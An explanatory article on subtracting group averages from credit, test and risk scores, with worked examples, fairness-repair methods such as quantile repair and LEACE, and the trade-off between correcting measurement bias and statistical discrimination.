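# Scoring people relative to their own group: when subtracting group averages makes a credit or risk score fairer, and when it discriminates

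## What it means to score people against their own group's average

Scoring people relative to their own group means subtracting the group's average from each member's score. The result is how far each person is above or below that average. Suppose two loan applicants, Ana and Ben, both have a credit score of 660. Ana's group averages 700 and Ben's averages 640, so Ana is 40 points below her group's average and Ben is 20 points above his. The two groups are the same size, so the overall average is 670. If the lender adds 670 to each difference to return to the usual scale, Ana's score becomes 630 and Ben's becomes 690. A lender that approves anyone with a score of 650 or more would lend to both applicants based on their raw scores, but only to Ben based on the adjusted scores.

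Statisticians call the operation de-meaning or centring. Each person's new score x' is

x' = x − (group average) + (overall average)

Centring changes every score in a group by the same number of points, so the ranking within the group stays the same. The average over the whole population doesn't change either. The group gap, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, disappears. For Ana's and Ben's groups, it was 60 points. Most of the argument over centring concerns protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts differential treatment.

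### How a credit score comes about

A credit score predicts how someone will handle credit, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. Companies compute it from the person's credit reports, and most scores run from 300 to 850, according to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the model builder takes a sample of credit records from one date and checks 18 to 24 months later which of those people defaulted or fell seriously behind. This result, called the outcome label, is what the score is supposed to predict. Defaults are rare, and by a traditional rule of thumb the sample needs at least 1,500 of them.

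The builder then turns the earlier records into features, the inputs to the score, such as how often the person paid late, how much of their credit limit they use, and how long they have had accounts. Using a statistical model, the builder picks the features that best predict the outcome, typically eight to fifteen, and assigns points to each value or range of values. The score is the sum of the points. Each lender chooses its own cutoff, the score below which it refuses an application, and many also set interest rates by score. The scores separate good risks from bad ones. The Federal Reserve Board cites figures from Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, in which about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1 percent among those at 760 or above.

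American credit records do not contain race or sex, and federal rules keep both out of credit-scoring models. To find out whether average scores differed by race, the Federal Reserve Board's staff had to match the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The Board reported that black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than non-Hispanic white and Asian Americans, and that people under 30 had lower scores than older people. A lender that wanted to subtract the average for each applicant's race or sex would therefore need information that the ordinary credit record lacks.

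### Centring the score, the features or the labels

A lender can subtract group averages at different points in this chain. With Ana and Ben, the lender subtracted them from the finished score, which computer scientists call post-processing. A lender can also subtract group averages from the features before the model turns them into a score. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) sets out the usual scheme, which classes this as pre-processing.

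If a score is a plain weighted sum of its features and the weights stay fixed, centring every feature gives the same result as centring the total, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. But credit scores usually assign points to ranges of a feature, and then the results can differ. Suppose a model gives more points to people who use less than half of their credit limit, and members of one group use on average 6 percentage points more of their limit than the population does. Centring this feature subtracts 6 percentage points from every member's usage. Someone at 54 percent drops to 48 and gains the extra points, while someone at 70 percent drops to 64 and gains nothing. Scores within the group therefore change by different amounts, and some people overtake others. The results also differ if the lender centres only some of the features, or if the model's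 builder re-estimates the weights on the centred data, since part of a feature's original weight may have come from its correlation with group differences.

Fairlearn, a free programming library for reducing group differences in automated decisions, includes a tool for this adjustment. It fits a linear regression of each feature on group membership and keeps only what the regression leaves unexplained. When a single column records which of two groups each person belongs to, the result matches the formula above. A setting called alpha allows partial adjustment; at 0.5, the tool closes half of each gap between the group averages. The worked example in Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide uses hospital records and removes the correlation between being African American and features such as time spent in hospital. The tool deletes the group column before the data goes to the model, but the final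 decision still depends on race because the user has to supply that column for every new person so the tool can adjust their data.

The disparate impact remover is a stronger method related to centring. It edits feature values by group while keeping each person's rank within the group, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) lists it among the widely studied methods. Unlike centring, which shifts each group's scores without changing their spread, the remover also makes the shapes of the groups' distributions more similar. MathWorks' *Bias Mitigation in Credit Scoring by Disparate Impact Removal* demonstrates it on credit data in a commercial package.

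The remaining place to intervene is in the outcome labels, and the case for doing so can be quite strong. In *Normalise for Fairness*, Mohamed and Schuller (2022) used 10,000 15-second video clips of people talking. Crowd workers had compared the speakers in pairs, and their answers were used to rate each speaker's personality and whether they deserved a job interview. The ratings favoured women and white speakers and disfavoured black speakers. Before training a model to predict the ratings, Mohamed and Schuller subtracted each group's average, rescaled the group's spread to match that of the whole sample, and added back the overall average. The correlation between the predicted interview rating and being black shrank from −0.13 to −0.06 when they adjusted for race, and the correlation with being a woman shrank from 0.09 to 0.01 when they adjusted for sex.

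Few people would defend a stranger's impression of a 15-second clip as the truth about a job candidate, so little seems lost by overriding it. But the adjusted ratings can't be checked against a later outcome, as a credit score can be checked against defaults. Besides pointing to error in the ratings, Mohamed and Schuller argue that a model's outputs should reflect equal opportunity, and they equalise the groups even though they cite research in which women and men differ somewhat in self-reported personality.

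### Where comparison within a group is ordinary

Doctors routinely compare children with their own group. The CDC, the American public health agency, explains growth charts with the example of a five-year-old girl at the 25th percentile for weight, who weighs as much as or more than 25 percent of the five-year-old girls in the reference population. It also defines the z-score as the child's value minus the reference average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread). Subtracting the average centres the value, and dividing by the standard deviation changes its scale. Few people would call this unfair to ten-year-olds, who weigh more. According to the CDC's *What Are Clinical Growth Charts?*, the charts help spot possible health or nutrition problems, and for that a doctor needs to know what is usual at the girl's age. To work out a dose of medicine by weight,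 the same doctor would use her weight in kilograms.

Even with growth charts, someone has to choose the comparison group. The CDC's American charts separate children by age and sex but not by race, and *2000 CDC Growth Charts for the United States* presents them as a national set that better represents the country's racial and ethnic diversity. For children under two, the CDC recommends the World Health Organization's charts, which are based on healthy, well-supported children in six countries. The CDC's *Growth Charts* says these describe how children should grow, not merely how they do grow in one time and place. If a doctor compared underfed children only with other underfed children, most of them would look normal, because subtracting a group's average also removes the effect of whatever has harmed the whole group.

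School selection also uses age norms, but unlike a growth chart, it can give one child a place at another's expense. Parts of England still use a test called the 11-plus to choose pupils for grammar schools, which are selective state schools. Buckinghamshire Council's *Guide to grammar schools and the Secondary Transfer Test* explains that the marking takes account of each child's age in years and months, and that a child needs an adjusted score of 121 to qualify, which the council expects about 37 percent to reach. CSSE, a group of selective schools in Essex, checks each year whether an age adjustment is necessary before making one. In its *11+ Standardisation Report* (2019), which covered 5,465 pupils, the statistical test was significant in both English and mathematics, so the schools adjusted both papers.

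A test of that kind can show that younger children score lower, but not that the lower scores understate their ability. For that, the schools rely on an assumption. Two adjudicators spelled it out in the Office of the Schools Adjudicator's *ADA3778 Stretford Grammar School* (2021), after an individual objected to the admission rules of an oversubscribed grammar school in Greater Manchester. Age adjustment, they wrote, assumes that a child's date of birth does not affect innate ability but may affect performance in the test. They noted that the oldest candidates have lived nearly a year longer than the youngest, and that children meet more than a thousand new words a year. They also cited research showing that summer-born children, the youngest in an English school year, do worse in tests. The objector replied that widespread tutoring made the adjustment pointless. The adjudicators answered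 that if tutoring raised every child's marks, the gap would remain at a higher level, and they let the adjustment stand.

Northern Ireland's version of the 11-plus corrected for age and then also ranked boys and girls in separate lists. From 1987, the top 27 percent of boys and the top 27 percent of girls earned a free grammar school place (Gallagher, *Education and Religion in Northern Ireland*). The reasoning was that boys would catch up with girls later (Gallagher 1990, *Girls are better than Boys?*). In a year when girls did better on the test, a girl therefore needed a higher mark than a boy to earn a place. The separate lists ended in 1988 after a court case backed by the Equal Opportunities Commission. That July, an MP asked what the government would do for the girls who had lost out that year, and the minister declined to comment on a case still before the courts (Hansard 1988). By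 then, American employment services had for several years been ranking job applicants within their own racial group, a practice called race-norming that Congress banned in 1991.

The arithmetic is much the same for age, sex and race, so the objection must rest on other differences. One is that everyone over 30 was once under 30, so a rule that favours the young evens out to some extent over a lifetime, whereas a rule that favours one race or sex does not. American credit rules draw a similar line, allowing lenders to consider age in restricted ways but not race. Another difference is the cause of the gap. The adjudicators could explain why an August birthday lowers a ten-year-old's marks, and the reason doesn't reveal much about the child's promise. The causes of racial gaps in credit scores are in dispute, and some possible causes, such as lower wealth, may affect repayment itself. A school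 is trying to judge what a child could do after a few more months of growing up, but a lender needs to predict whether an applicant will repay over the next two years, and a misfortune shared by the applicant's whole group can still lead to a missed payment.

### The terms of the dispute

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. For example, if 5 percent of the people who score 660 in Ana's group default, so do 5 percent of those who score 660 in Ben's. Actual credit scores don't meet this standard. The Federal Reserve Board found that black borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often than their scores predicted.

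Parity means equal results between groups, and it can refer to average scores or to approval rates. Centring always gives the groups the same average score, as when Ana's and Ben's groups both end up at 670. The lender may still approve a different share of each group, because one group's scores may spread more widely around that average.

The remaining two terms come from American law. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender approves Ben but refuses Ana because of their race, although their raw scores are identical. Disparate impact is the effect of a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. For example, a lender might refuse everyone with less than five years of credit history, which excludes most recent immigrants, even though requiring a shorter history would work as well. Leaving the protected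 trait out of a model guards against disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because other features may correlate with the trait. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes this point about race and gender. Computer scientists often use "disparate impact" more narrowly, for a ratio. Under that paper's definition, disparate impact exists when one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 80 percent of the other's, so a lender that approves 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of another has a disparate impact whatever its reasons.

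Supporters of centring claim that it repairs a biased measure. Suppose the whole 60-point gap between Ana's group and Ben's came from a measurement shift, an error that raises or lowers the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount. For example, people in Ben's group might mostly rent, and the credit agencies might never learn of rent paid on time. Ben would then be a better risk than Ana by 60 points, which is the difference between his centred score of 690 and her 630. Opponents claim that centring is discrimination by group. If the gap is real and the raw scores are right, Ana and Ben are equally likely to repay, and the lender has turned Ana away because of her group. Even if the gap is an error and centring makes the scores more accurate, the lender has still given two people with identical raw scores different answers because of their groups. Both claims can therefore be true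 of the same loan decision.

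## How subtracting a group average changes decisions

Centring a score has the same effect on approvals as leaving the score alone and giving each group its own cutoff. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose centred score is at least t. It then approves a person with a raw score of x if

x − (group average) + (overall average) ≥ t

Moving the two averages to the other side gives

x ≥ t + (group average − overall average)

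The same people meet both conditions. If a group averages 30 points above or below the population, its raw cutoff is correspondingly 30 points higher or lower.

For example, suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores, each with a standard deviation of 50. A averages 700 and B averages 640. With a cutoff of 680 on the raw score, the lender approves about 65.5 percent of A and 21.2 percent of B. After centring, both groups average 670, and the lender approves about 42.1 percent of each with the same cutoff. It would approve the same people by applying raw cutoffs of 710 to A and 650 to B.

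Most applicants get the same decision either way. The only changes are that about 23 percent of A, those who score between 680 and 710, are now denied loans, and about 21 percent of B, those who score between 650 and 680, are now approved. Total approvals fall from 43.4 to 42.1 percent of applicants, but the lender could restore them by lowering the centred cutoff by about two points.

Employers have used the same adjustment under other names. *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing* (Sackett and Wilk, 1994) compares ways of adjusting job applicants' test scores. Bonus points add a constant to every score in one group, and separate cutoffs set a lower pass mark for that group. By the algebra above, these are the same policy, and giving B 60 bonus points puts all applicants in the same order as centring does. An employer can also rank each group separately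 and take a fixed share from the top of each, as Northern Ireland did with boys and girls.

With banding, the employer instead treats all scores within a range, say 680 to 700, as tied and chooses among the tied applicants on other grounds, such as experience. This doesn't always raise hiring from the lower-scoring group. Sackett and Wilk also covered adjustments to the test itself, such as scoring different questions for each group or dropping questions that one group finds harder.

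### Centring the features of a linear model

A lender that centres the features has to decide whether to refit the model. If it keeps the old weights, each person's score moves by the feature's weight times the difference between their group's average and the overall average. Suppose a model gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and group B's average income is $5,000 below the overall average. Centring income then adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group B.

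If the lender refits the model, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the new weights. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a variable's slope in a least-squares regression doesn't change if the modeller first subtracts the part of that variable that the other variables can predict. When the other variable is group membership, this leaves the centred feature, as with Fairlearn's tool. A model fitted on centred features therefore has the same slopes as one fitted on the raw features plus an indicator for each group. The textbook adds that this result requires centring the feature but not the outcome.

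The two models have the same slopes but make different predictions. With a single feature and a model that includes group indicators,

prediction = (group's outcome rate) + slope × (feature − group average)

whereas for the model fitted on centred features,

prediction = (overall outcome rate) + slope × (feature − group average)

The last term averages zero within each group, so the centred model's average prediction in every group is the overall rate. Its average error for each group is the difference between that group's outcome rate and the overall rate.

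Suppose that within each group, the default rate falls by one percentage point with each extra year of credit history. Group A averages 12 years of history and a 4 percent default rate, group B averages 8 years and 10 percent, and the overall averages are 10 years and 7 percent. For people with 10 years of history, the model with group indicators predicts a 6 percent risk in A and 8 percent in B. The centred model predicts 9 percent for the member of A, who is two years below the group's average, and 5 percent for the member of B, who is two years above. If the recorded default rates are right, the centred model's prediction is three points too high for the member of A and three too low for the member of B, so it wrongly ranks the member of A as the greater risk. A model that ignored group altogether would predict 7 percent for both.

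The result is exact only for least squares. It holds approximately for logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 and is the usual method for credit scorecards.

A modeller can also choose a compromise between the two models. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) describes a method by Komiyama and colleagues that fits a regression on centred features plus a separate group term, and limits how much that term may contribute. Setting the limit to zero removes the group term and leaves the centred model, which gives every group the same average prediction.

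### What equal averages leave unequal

Centred scores can still produce different approval rates if one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose A's standard deviation is still 50 but B's is 40, and the lender reserves its best interest rate for people with centred scores of 750 or more. That cutoff is 1.6 standard deviations above the average for A and 2 for B, so about 5.5 percent of A qualify but only 2.3 percent of B. At a cutoff of 590, B has the advantage, with about 97.7 percent passing compared with 94.5 percent of A. The approval rates are equal only at a cutoff of 670, the average for both groups, where half of each group passes.

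Sackett and Wilk saw the same weakness in bonus points. If the lower-scoring group also has the smaller standard deviation, its pass rate can still be much lower than the other group's after the adjustment. A small difference in average scores also has a larger effect on relative pass rates when the cutoff is high. If half of one group passes, the other group's pass rate falls below 80 percent of that rate when its average is about 0.25 standard deviations lower. If only a tenth passes, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations is enough.

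The simplest remedy is to standardise, as Mohamed and Schuller did with the interview ratings:

x' = (overall average) + (target standard deviation) × (x − group average) / (group's standard deviation)

With a target of 50, a cutoff of 750 now admits 5.5 percent of both groups. For B, this is equivalent to a raw cutoff of 704, compared with 720 under centring alone. Standardising gives equal approval rates at every cutoff if the two curves have the same shape, as two normal curves do. If only one group's scores have a long tail, differences in approval rates remain.

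### Matching whole distributions

Percentiles remove differences of shape too. Write F(x) for the share of a person's own group that scores x or less. A within-group percentile score is simply

x' = F(x)

and an employer that takes everyone above the 95th percentile takes 5 percent of each group, give or take ties. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the American employment service computed such percentiles within three groups: black, Hispanic and other. The drawback is that percentiles discard the original units. In group A, a step from the 50th to the 51st percentile is worth about one point of raw score, and a step from the 98th to the 99th about 14.

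To keep a score in its usual units, a lender can convert the percentile back into points. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, do this with the method that software packages now call the disparate impact remover. Write Q(u) for the score at percentile u in a given group. Their repaired value is

x' = median, across all groups, of Q(F(x))

With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two groups' corresponding scores. In a made-up example, women average 550 on a school test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man who scores 500 is two standard deviations above the men's average. A woman equally far above the women's average scores 750, so both receive 625. The method also allows partial repair, which moves each score only a chosen fraction of the way to its fully repaired value.

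Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, take an average instead of a median and weight each group by its share p of the population:

x' = sum, across all groups, of p × Q(F(x))

The formula adjusts the finished prediction by moving every group onto a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, among all adjustments that give every group the same distribution of predictions, this one has the smallest mean squared distance from the best unadjusted prediction. If the groups' distributions differ only in their averages, Q(F(x)) is x minus one group's average plus another's, and the formula reduces to centring. Centring is therefore the least disruptive way to equalise A and B when both have a standard deviation of 50, but it does not equalise them when B's is 40.

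Johndrow and Lum's method uses the distribution of the whole population as the target. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, replace each value with

x' = Q(F(x)), with Q taken from the whole population

For a single score, this leaves the total number of approvals unchanged. The table applies the methods with a cutoff of 750 to groups A and B, whose scores have standard deviations of 50 and 40.

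| Method | Share of A that passes | Share of B that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| Centring | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Standardising to a standard deviation of 50 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Quantile repair or Wasserstein barycentre | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Johndrow and Lum | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The last three rows differ only in how many people pass at 750. A lender with a fixed number of loans to give would pick the same people under all three methods, since each ranks applicants by their standing within their own group.

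Equalising the distributions of two groups' scores can still change the order of people within a group. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* gives an example in which two women have loan scores of 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, have 0.75 and 0.50. If a loan officer cuts Carl's score to 0.25, the men have the same pair of scores as the women, but Carl now ranks below Dan, whose application is weaker.

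Several features raise a further difficulty, because adjusting them one at a time doesn't guarantee equal predictions. Suppose income and savings rise together in group A but are unrelated in group B. After separate adjustments, each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but their sum still spreads more widely in A, where high incomes and high savings coincide. Johndrow and Lum showed the problem with 10,000 simulated records: separate adjustment left one group's predictions with a much longer upper tail. They solve it with a chain. The modeller adjusts the first feature for group, the second for group and the adjusted first feature, and so on:

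x'ⱼ = Qⱼ(F(xⱼ, given group and x'₁ … x'ⱼ₋₁))

Counts such as prior offences need an extra step, because many people share the value zero. Johndrow and Lum give each of these people a random position within the tied range, repeat the procedure 50 times and average the predictions, so no one's result depends much on a single random draw.

### What the adjustments cost in accuracy

The loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured it by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad outcomes that a model classifies correctly. On 48,842 census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, full repair by sex lowered balanced accuracy from about 74 to 72 percent. On 1,000 German credit records, full repair by age, split at 25, lowered it from about 72 to 50 percent, no better than random guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspected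 that the difference was due to the data. A lender can't tell in advance how much accuracy it would lose, so it would have to test the repair on its own records.

Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while accuracy within groups changes. Johndrow and Lum predicted re-arrest within two years for defendants in Broward County, Florida, from their age, sex and criminal record. After they adjusted for race, the predicted risks had nearly the same distribution in every racial group. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a person who was later re-arrested has a higher predicted risk than one who wasn't, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. But among defendants whom the model classed as likely to be re-arrested, the share who were in fact re-arrested rose from 71 to 75 percent for African Americans and fell from 67 to 63 percent for white defendants.

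As the regression example above suggests, an adjustment that removes a recorded difference between groups understates the recorded risk in the group with the higher rate and overstates it in the other. Among people who weren't re-arrested, the share classed as likely to be (the false positive rate) fell from 24 to 18 percent for African Americans and rose from 13 to 22 percent for white defendants. The gap narrowed, but white defendants now had the higher rate. Johndrow and Lum accept the loss of predictive accuracy because they regard re-arrest as a racially biased record of reoffending, in which case the higher recorded rate is partly an error.

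MathWorks's credit-scoring demonstration used age as the protected trait. The model gave 19 of the 22 test customers under 30 a default risk above 35 percent before the repair, and 10 after it. The share of customers above that threshold had been 54 percentage points higher in this group than among customers aged 45 to 59, and the gap shrank to 8 points. Part of the change came from the older group, whose share rose from 32 to 37 percent. With only 22 young customers, each one changes their group's share by more than four points, so the demonstration shows how the method works but gives little indication of how well it would perform elsewhere.

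Small groups are a problem for any method that needs a whole distribution, because estimating every percentile takes far more people than estimating an average. Chzhen and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any data and any starting model. The largest difference between two groups' pass rates, across all cutoffs, is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. This limit is 6 percentage points for 10,000 people, but for 100 people it is 60 points, which guarantees almost nothing, although the actual difference may be much smaller.

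The more recent *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* tested four methods and reported that quantile repair made little or no difference to group fairness. On the census data, for example, the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes was 0.360 both before and after the repair. This ratio could not have changed, because it was calculated from the recorded outcomes and quantile repair edits only the features, so it doesn't count against the repair. The published results for trained models cover a different method, reweighing, which gives some records more influence than others.

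*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) adapts the barycentre method so that the groups' distributions of predictions have to match only beyond a chosen threshold, rather than throughout. For a lender with a single cutoff, differences among people far below it may not matter.

### Whether a model can still work out the group

Centring every feature prevents a linear model from reconstructing the protected trait from the remaining data. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from the internal data of language models, proves that a linear model can predict group membership no better than a constant guess if and only if every feature has the same average in every group. The proof covers every convex measure of error, including the standard ones for fitting linear and logistic regressions.

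A linear model's average error is at least as large as it would be if everyone had their group's average features. If those averages are identical, the model can't tell the groups apart and can do no better than it would by ignoring the features. Conversely, the model can use any difference in the averages to help tell the groups apart.

*LEACE* also proves that when each person's group is known, the smallest edit with this guarantee is the residual from a regression on group, plus a constant, which is the same as centring. When the features have equal averages across groups, so does every linear score computed from them. The paper calls this statistical parity, but approval rates can still differ between groups.

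A flexible model can still infer group membership from differences that centring doesn't remove, such as differences in spread. After centring, A and B both average 670, so a linear model can't use a high or low score to tell them apart. But A has a standard deviation of 50 and B has one of 40, so extreme scores in either direction are more common in A. Guessing "A" for every score more than about 45 points from 670, and "B" for the rest, is right about 55 percent of the time. That is a small advantage from a single feature, but a model with many features can combine such differences, including differences in how the features correlate.

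Even for a linear score, the guarantee doesn't cover every use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that such a score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. Suppose nine in ten members of one group score 680 and the tenth scores 580, while everyone in another group scores 670. Both groups average 670, but a randomly chosen member of the first outranks a randomly chosen member of the second 90 percent of the time.

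*LEACE* tested its method on short biographies that the language model BERT had converted into lists of numbers. After the edit, a logistic regression could identify a person's gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a model predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession model on the edited data, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158. The paper conjectures that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no edit can preserve the useful information and also prevent every non-linear model from recovering the removed trait.

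### When the lender has to guess the group

The edit in the biographies test can be applied without knowing a new person's group, unlike centring. The researchers fitted it on people whose gender they knew and then applied the same formula to everyone. This works only because there are many features. With a single score, applying the same linear formula ax + b to everyone multiplies the gap between the group averages by a, so the gap closes only if a is zero and everyone gets the same score.

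Lenders often don't know an applicant's group, partly because credit law limits what they may ask. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* explains that even when a bank has this information, the team that builds the models commonly can't see it, and a separate compliance team checks the results for fairness. The paper proposes that the compliance team adjust the data before giving it to the modeling team.

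A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group can estimate it. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) regresses the features on estimated group membership and keeps the residuals. This removes the average differences between the estimated groups. Differences between the actual groups remain to the extent that the estimates are wrong.

A common way to estimate race or ethnicity in the United States is to combine surname and address using Bayes' rule. Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to B and the rest to A, and the share of B's members who live in the applicant's neighbourhood is four times the share of A's members who do. The odds of belonging to B are then (30/70) × 4, a probability of about 63 percent. If the applicant moves to a neighbourhood where the two shares are equal, the estimate drops to 30 percent. A lender that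 assigns each person to the more likely group would therefore move this applicant from B to A because of the new address.

Even moderate error rates in classifying people by group undo much of the adjustment. Suppose the lender misclassifies one in five members of each of the original groups, which average 700 and 640, regardless of score. The people it believes are in A then average 688, and those it believes are in B average 652. The lender therefore subtracts 18 points from the scores of people it places in A and adds 18 to the scores of those it places in B, instead of 30. A fifth of each group also gets the adjustment meant for the other, so the true group averages end up at about 689 and 651, leaving 38 points of the original 60-point gap. If the lender knew the true averages from another source and used the full 30 points, a gap of 24 points would remain.

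The people who lose most are members of B whom the lender misclassifies as members of A. With a cutoff of 680, they need a raw score of 698, compared with 662 if the lender had classified them correctly and 680 if it had not adjusted scores at all. Members of A whom it misclassifies as members of B benefit by the same amount.

These mistakes won't be random, because they depend on names and addresses. A member of B is most likely to be misclassified if they live where few others in B do, or have a surname that is common in A, perhaps through marriage or adoption. Such people may also have different credit scores from the rest of their group. Suppose the misclassified fifth of B averages 680 and the rest 630, while the mistakes in A are still random. The lender now subtracts 26 points from everyone it places in A. If the misclassified members' scores have a standard deviation of 50, a policy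 designed to help their group lowers their approval rate from 50 to about 30 percent.

A lender can make these errors smaller by subtracting a mix of the two group averages, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group. For the applicant with a 63 percent chance of belonging to B, the weighted average is about 662. If that applicant is in B, they gain 8 points instead of the 30 they would gain with correct centring. A neighbour with the same surname who belongs to A also gains 8 points, but would lose 30 with correct centring.

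## When the subtraction corrects an error and when it creates one

Centring removes the whole group gap, even if only part of it is error. A simple measurement model shows how much of the gap must be error for centring to make the score more accurate.

### A model of the score

Let T be a person's true creditworthiness, expressed on the same scale as the score. The lender can't see T. It sees

X = T + b + noise

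Here b is the group's measurement shift, which is negative for Ben's group in the earlier example of unrecorded rent. The noise is random error that averages to zero within the group, so a group's observed average is its true average plus b.

Because of the noise, someone who scores 40 points above their group's average has probably had some good luck, so the best guess is that their T is less than 40 points above average. Reliability determines how much less:

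reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of noise)

Within a group, the straight line that best predicts T from X has a slope equal to the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. The shift is a constant and the noise is unrelated to T, so the covariance is simply the variance of T, and the slope is the reliability. The line also passes through the point where T and X are both average. Therefore

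best estimate of T = (group's true average) + reliability × (X − group's observed average)

If T and the noise are normally distributed, no other formula based on score and group has a smaller mean squared error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the same estimate for a test without a shift, as a weighted average of the person's score and the group's average. In a footnote, they regard the shift as inconsequential because an employer can add back the constant amount by which one group scores too low, but this is true only if the employer knows that amount.

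Centring keeps only the part of the formula in the last pair of brackets. If two groups have the same true average and the same reliability, the best estimate depends on that part in the same way for everyone, so centred scores rank people correctly. They still exaggerate the differences between people because they leave out the reliability, but a lender can correct this by recalculating the default rate for each centred score. If only the true averages differ, centring removes that difference, and two people with the same centred score have best estimates that differ by the gap between their groups' true averages.

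### Three explanations of a 60-point gap

Take groups A and B again, with observed averages of 700 and 640. Suppose that in each group the standard deviation is 40 for T and 30 for the noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of 50, and the reliability is 1,600/2,500, or 0.64. Group A's scores have no shift. One applicant from each group scores 680.

If the whole gap is real, the estimates are

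A: 700 + 0.64 × (680 − 700) = 687.2

B: 640 + 0.64 × (680 − 640) = 665.6

If both groups truly average 700 and the score understates everyone in B by 60 points, the estimate for A is unchanged and the estimate for B is 700 + 0.64 × 40 = 725.6. If half the gap is real, B's true average is 670 and the estimate for B is 670 + 0.64 × 40 = 695.6. The last column of the table gives the points a lender would have to add to B's raw scores to rank everyone correctly.

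| Real part of the gap | Best estimate for A | Best estimate for B | Correct addition to B's raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 687.2 | 665.6 | −33.8 |
| 30 points | 687.2 | 695.6 | +13.1 |
| None | 687.2 | 725.6 | +60 |

Centring always adds 60 points to B relative to A, so it is correct only in the last row. When half the gap is error, the raw score underrates B by 8.4 points compared with A, while centring overrates B by 30. A lender that knew half the gap was error would therefore rank people more accurately with the raw scores than with centred ones. Removing the 30-point shift and then applying the formula would be more accurate still.

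At the same raw score, the best estimate for B minus the best estimate for A is

reliability × (observed gap) − (real gap)

With these numbers, the raw score's error in comparing the groups is zero when the real gap is 38.4 points. Centring beats the raw score only if the real gap is less than half that, 19.2 points, so at least 68 percent of the observed gap must be error. If the score had no noise, the break-even point would be 50 percent.

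The size of the mistake is easiest to see among applicants near the cutoff. Centring with a cutoff of 680 again gives raw cutoffs of 710 for A and 650 for B. If the gap is all error, applicants at these two cutoffs have the same best estimate, 706.4. If the gap is all real, the lender rejects people in A with estimates just under 706.4 but approves people in B with estimates of 646.4.

All three explanations produce exactly the same scores, so a lender cannot tell from the scores which is true. It needs other evidence, such as repayment records, which may have their own errors. Mohamed and Schuller's method for adjusting interview ratings shows the difficulty. It assumes that ratings follow the same distribution in every group except for the average and the spread, and treats differences in both as bias. They prove that training on the adjusted ratings is equivalent to adding a covariance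 term to the usual squared error, so a good model will match the original ratings less closely, whether those ratings were biased or correct.

### Statistical discrimination

If the gap is real and the score is noisy, a lender that cared only about accuracy would do the opposite of centring and take points away from the group that already scores lower. The applicant from B who scores 680 has an estimate 21.6 points below that of the applicant from A with the same score, and would need to score about 714 to match it.

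Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines it as using an observable characteristic as a proxy for one that matters but can't be observed. It requires no hostility towards the group. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The traveller sometimes misses a better dinner, but the rule makes sense if hotel restaurants are worse at least half the time and checking isn't worthwhile.

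In Phelps's model, an employer sees each applicant's test score and skin colour, and believes that growing up black is a social disadvantage that lowers qualifications on average. The employer therefore predicts lower qualifications for a black applicant than for a white applicant with the same test score, by the same amount at every score. The belief might come from the employer's records or from prevailing opinion, and the formula works the same way whether the average is true or false. Likewise, if the lender believed the gap between A and B was all real when it was all error, it would put the applicant from B at 665.6 instead of 725.6. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination was of this kind, but wrote that being statistical made it no less damaging to its victims.

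Aigner and Cain dispute that Phelps's case is economic discrimination. They argue that each worker earns what the employer can expect them to produce, and that if the groups really differ, equal pay for equal test scores would underpay the more productive group. They also assume that employers know the true averages, because competitors would drive out a firm that persisted in a costly mistake. Onuchic (2022) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that accurate estimates average out to each group's true average, so two equally productive groups earn the same on average when pay is proportional to expected productivity. In the example, the estimates average 700 for A and 640 for B, which matches the real gap.

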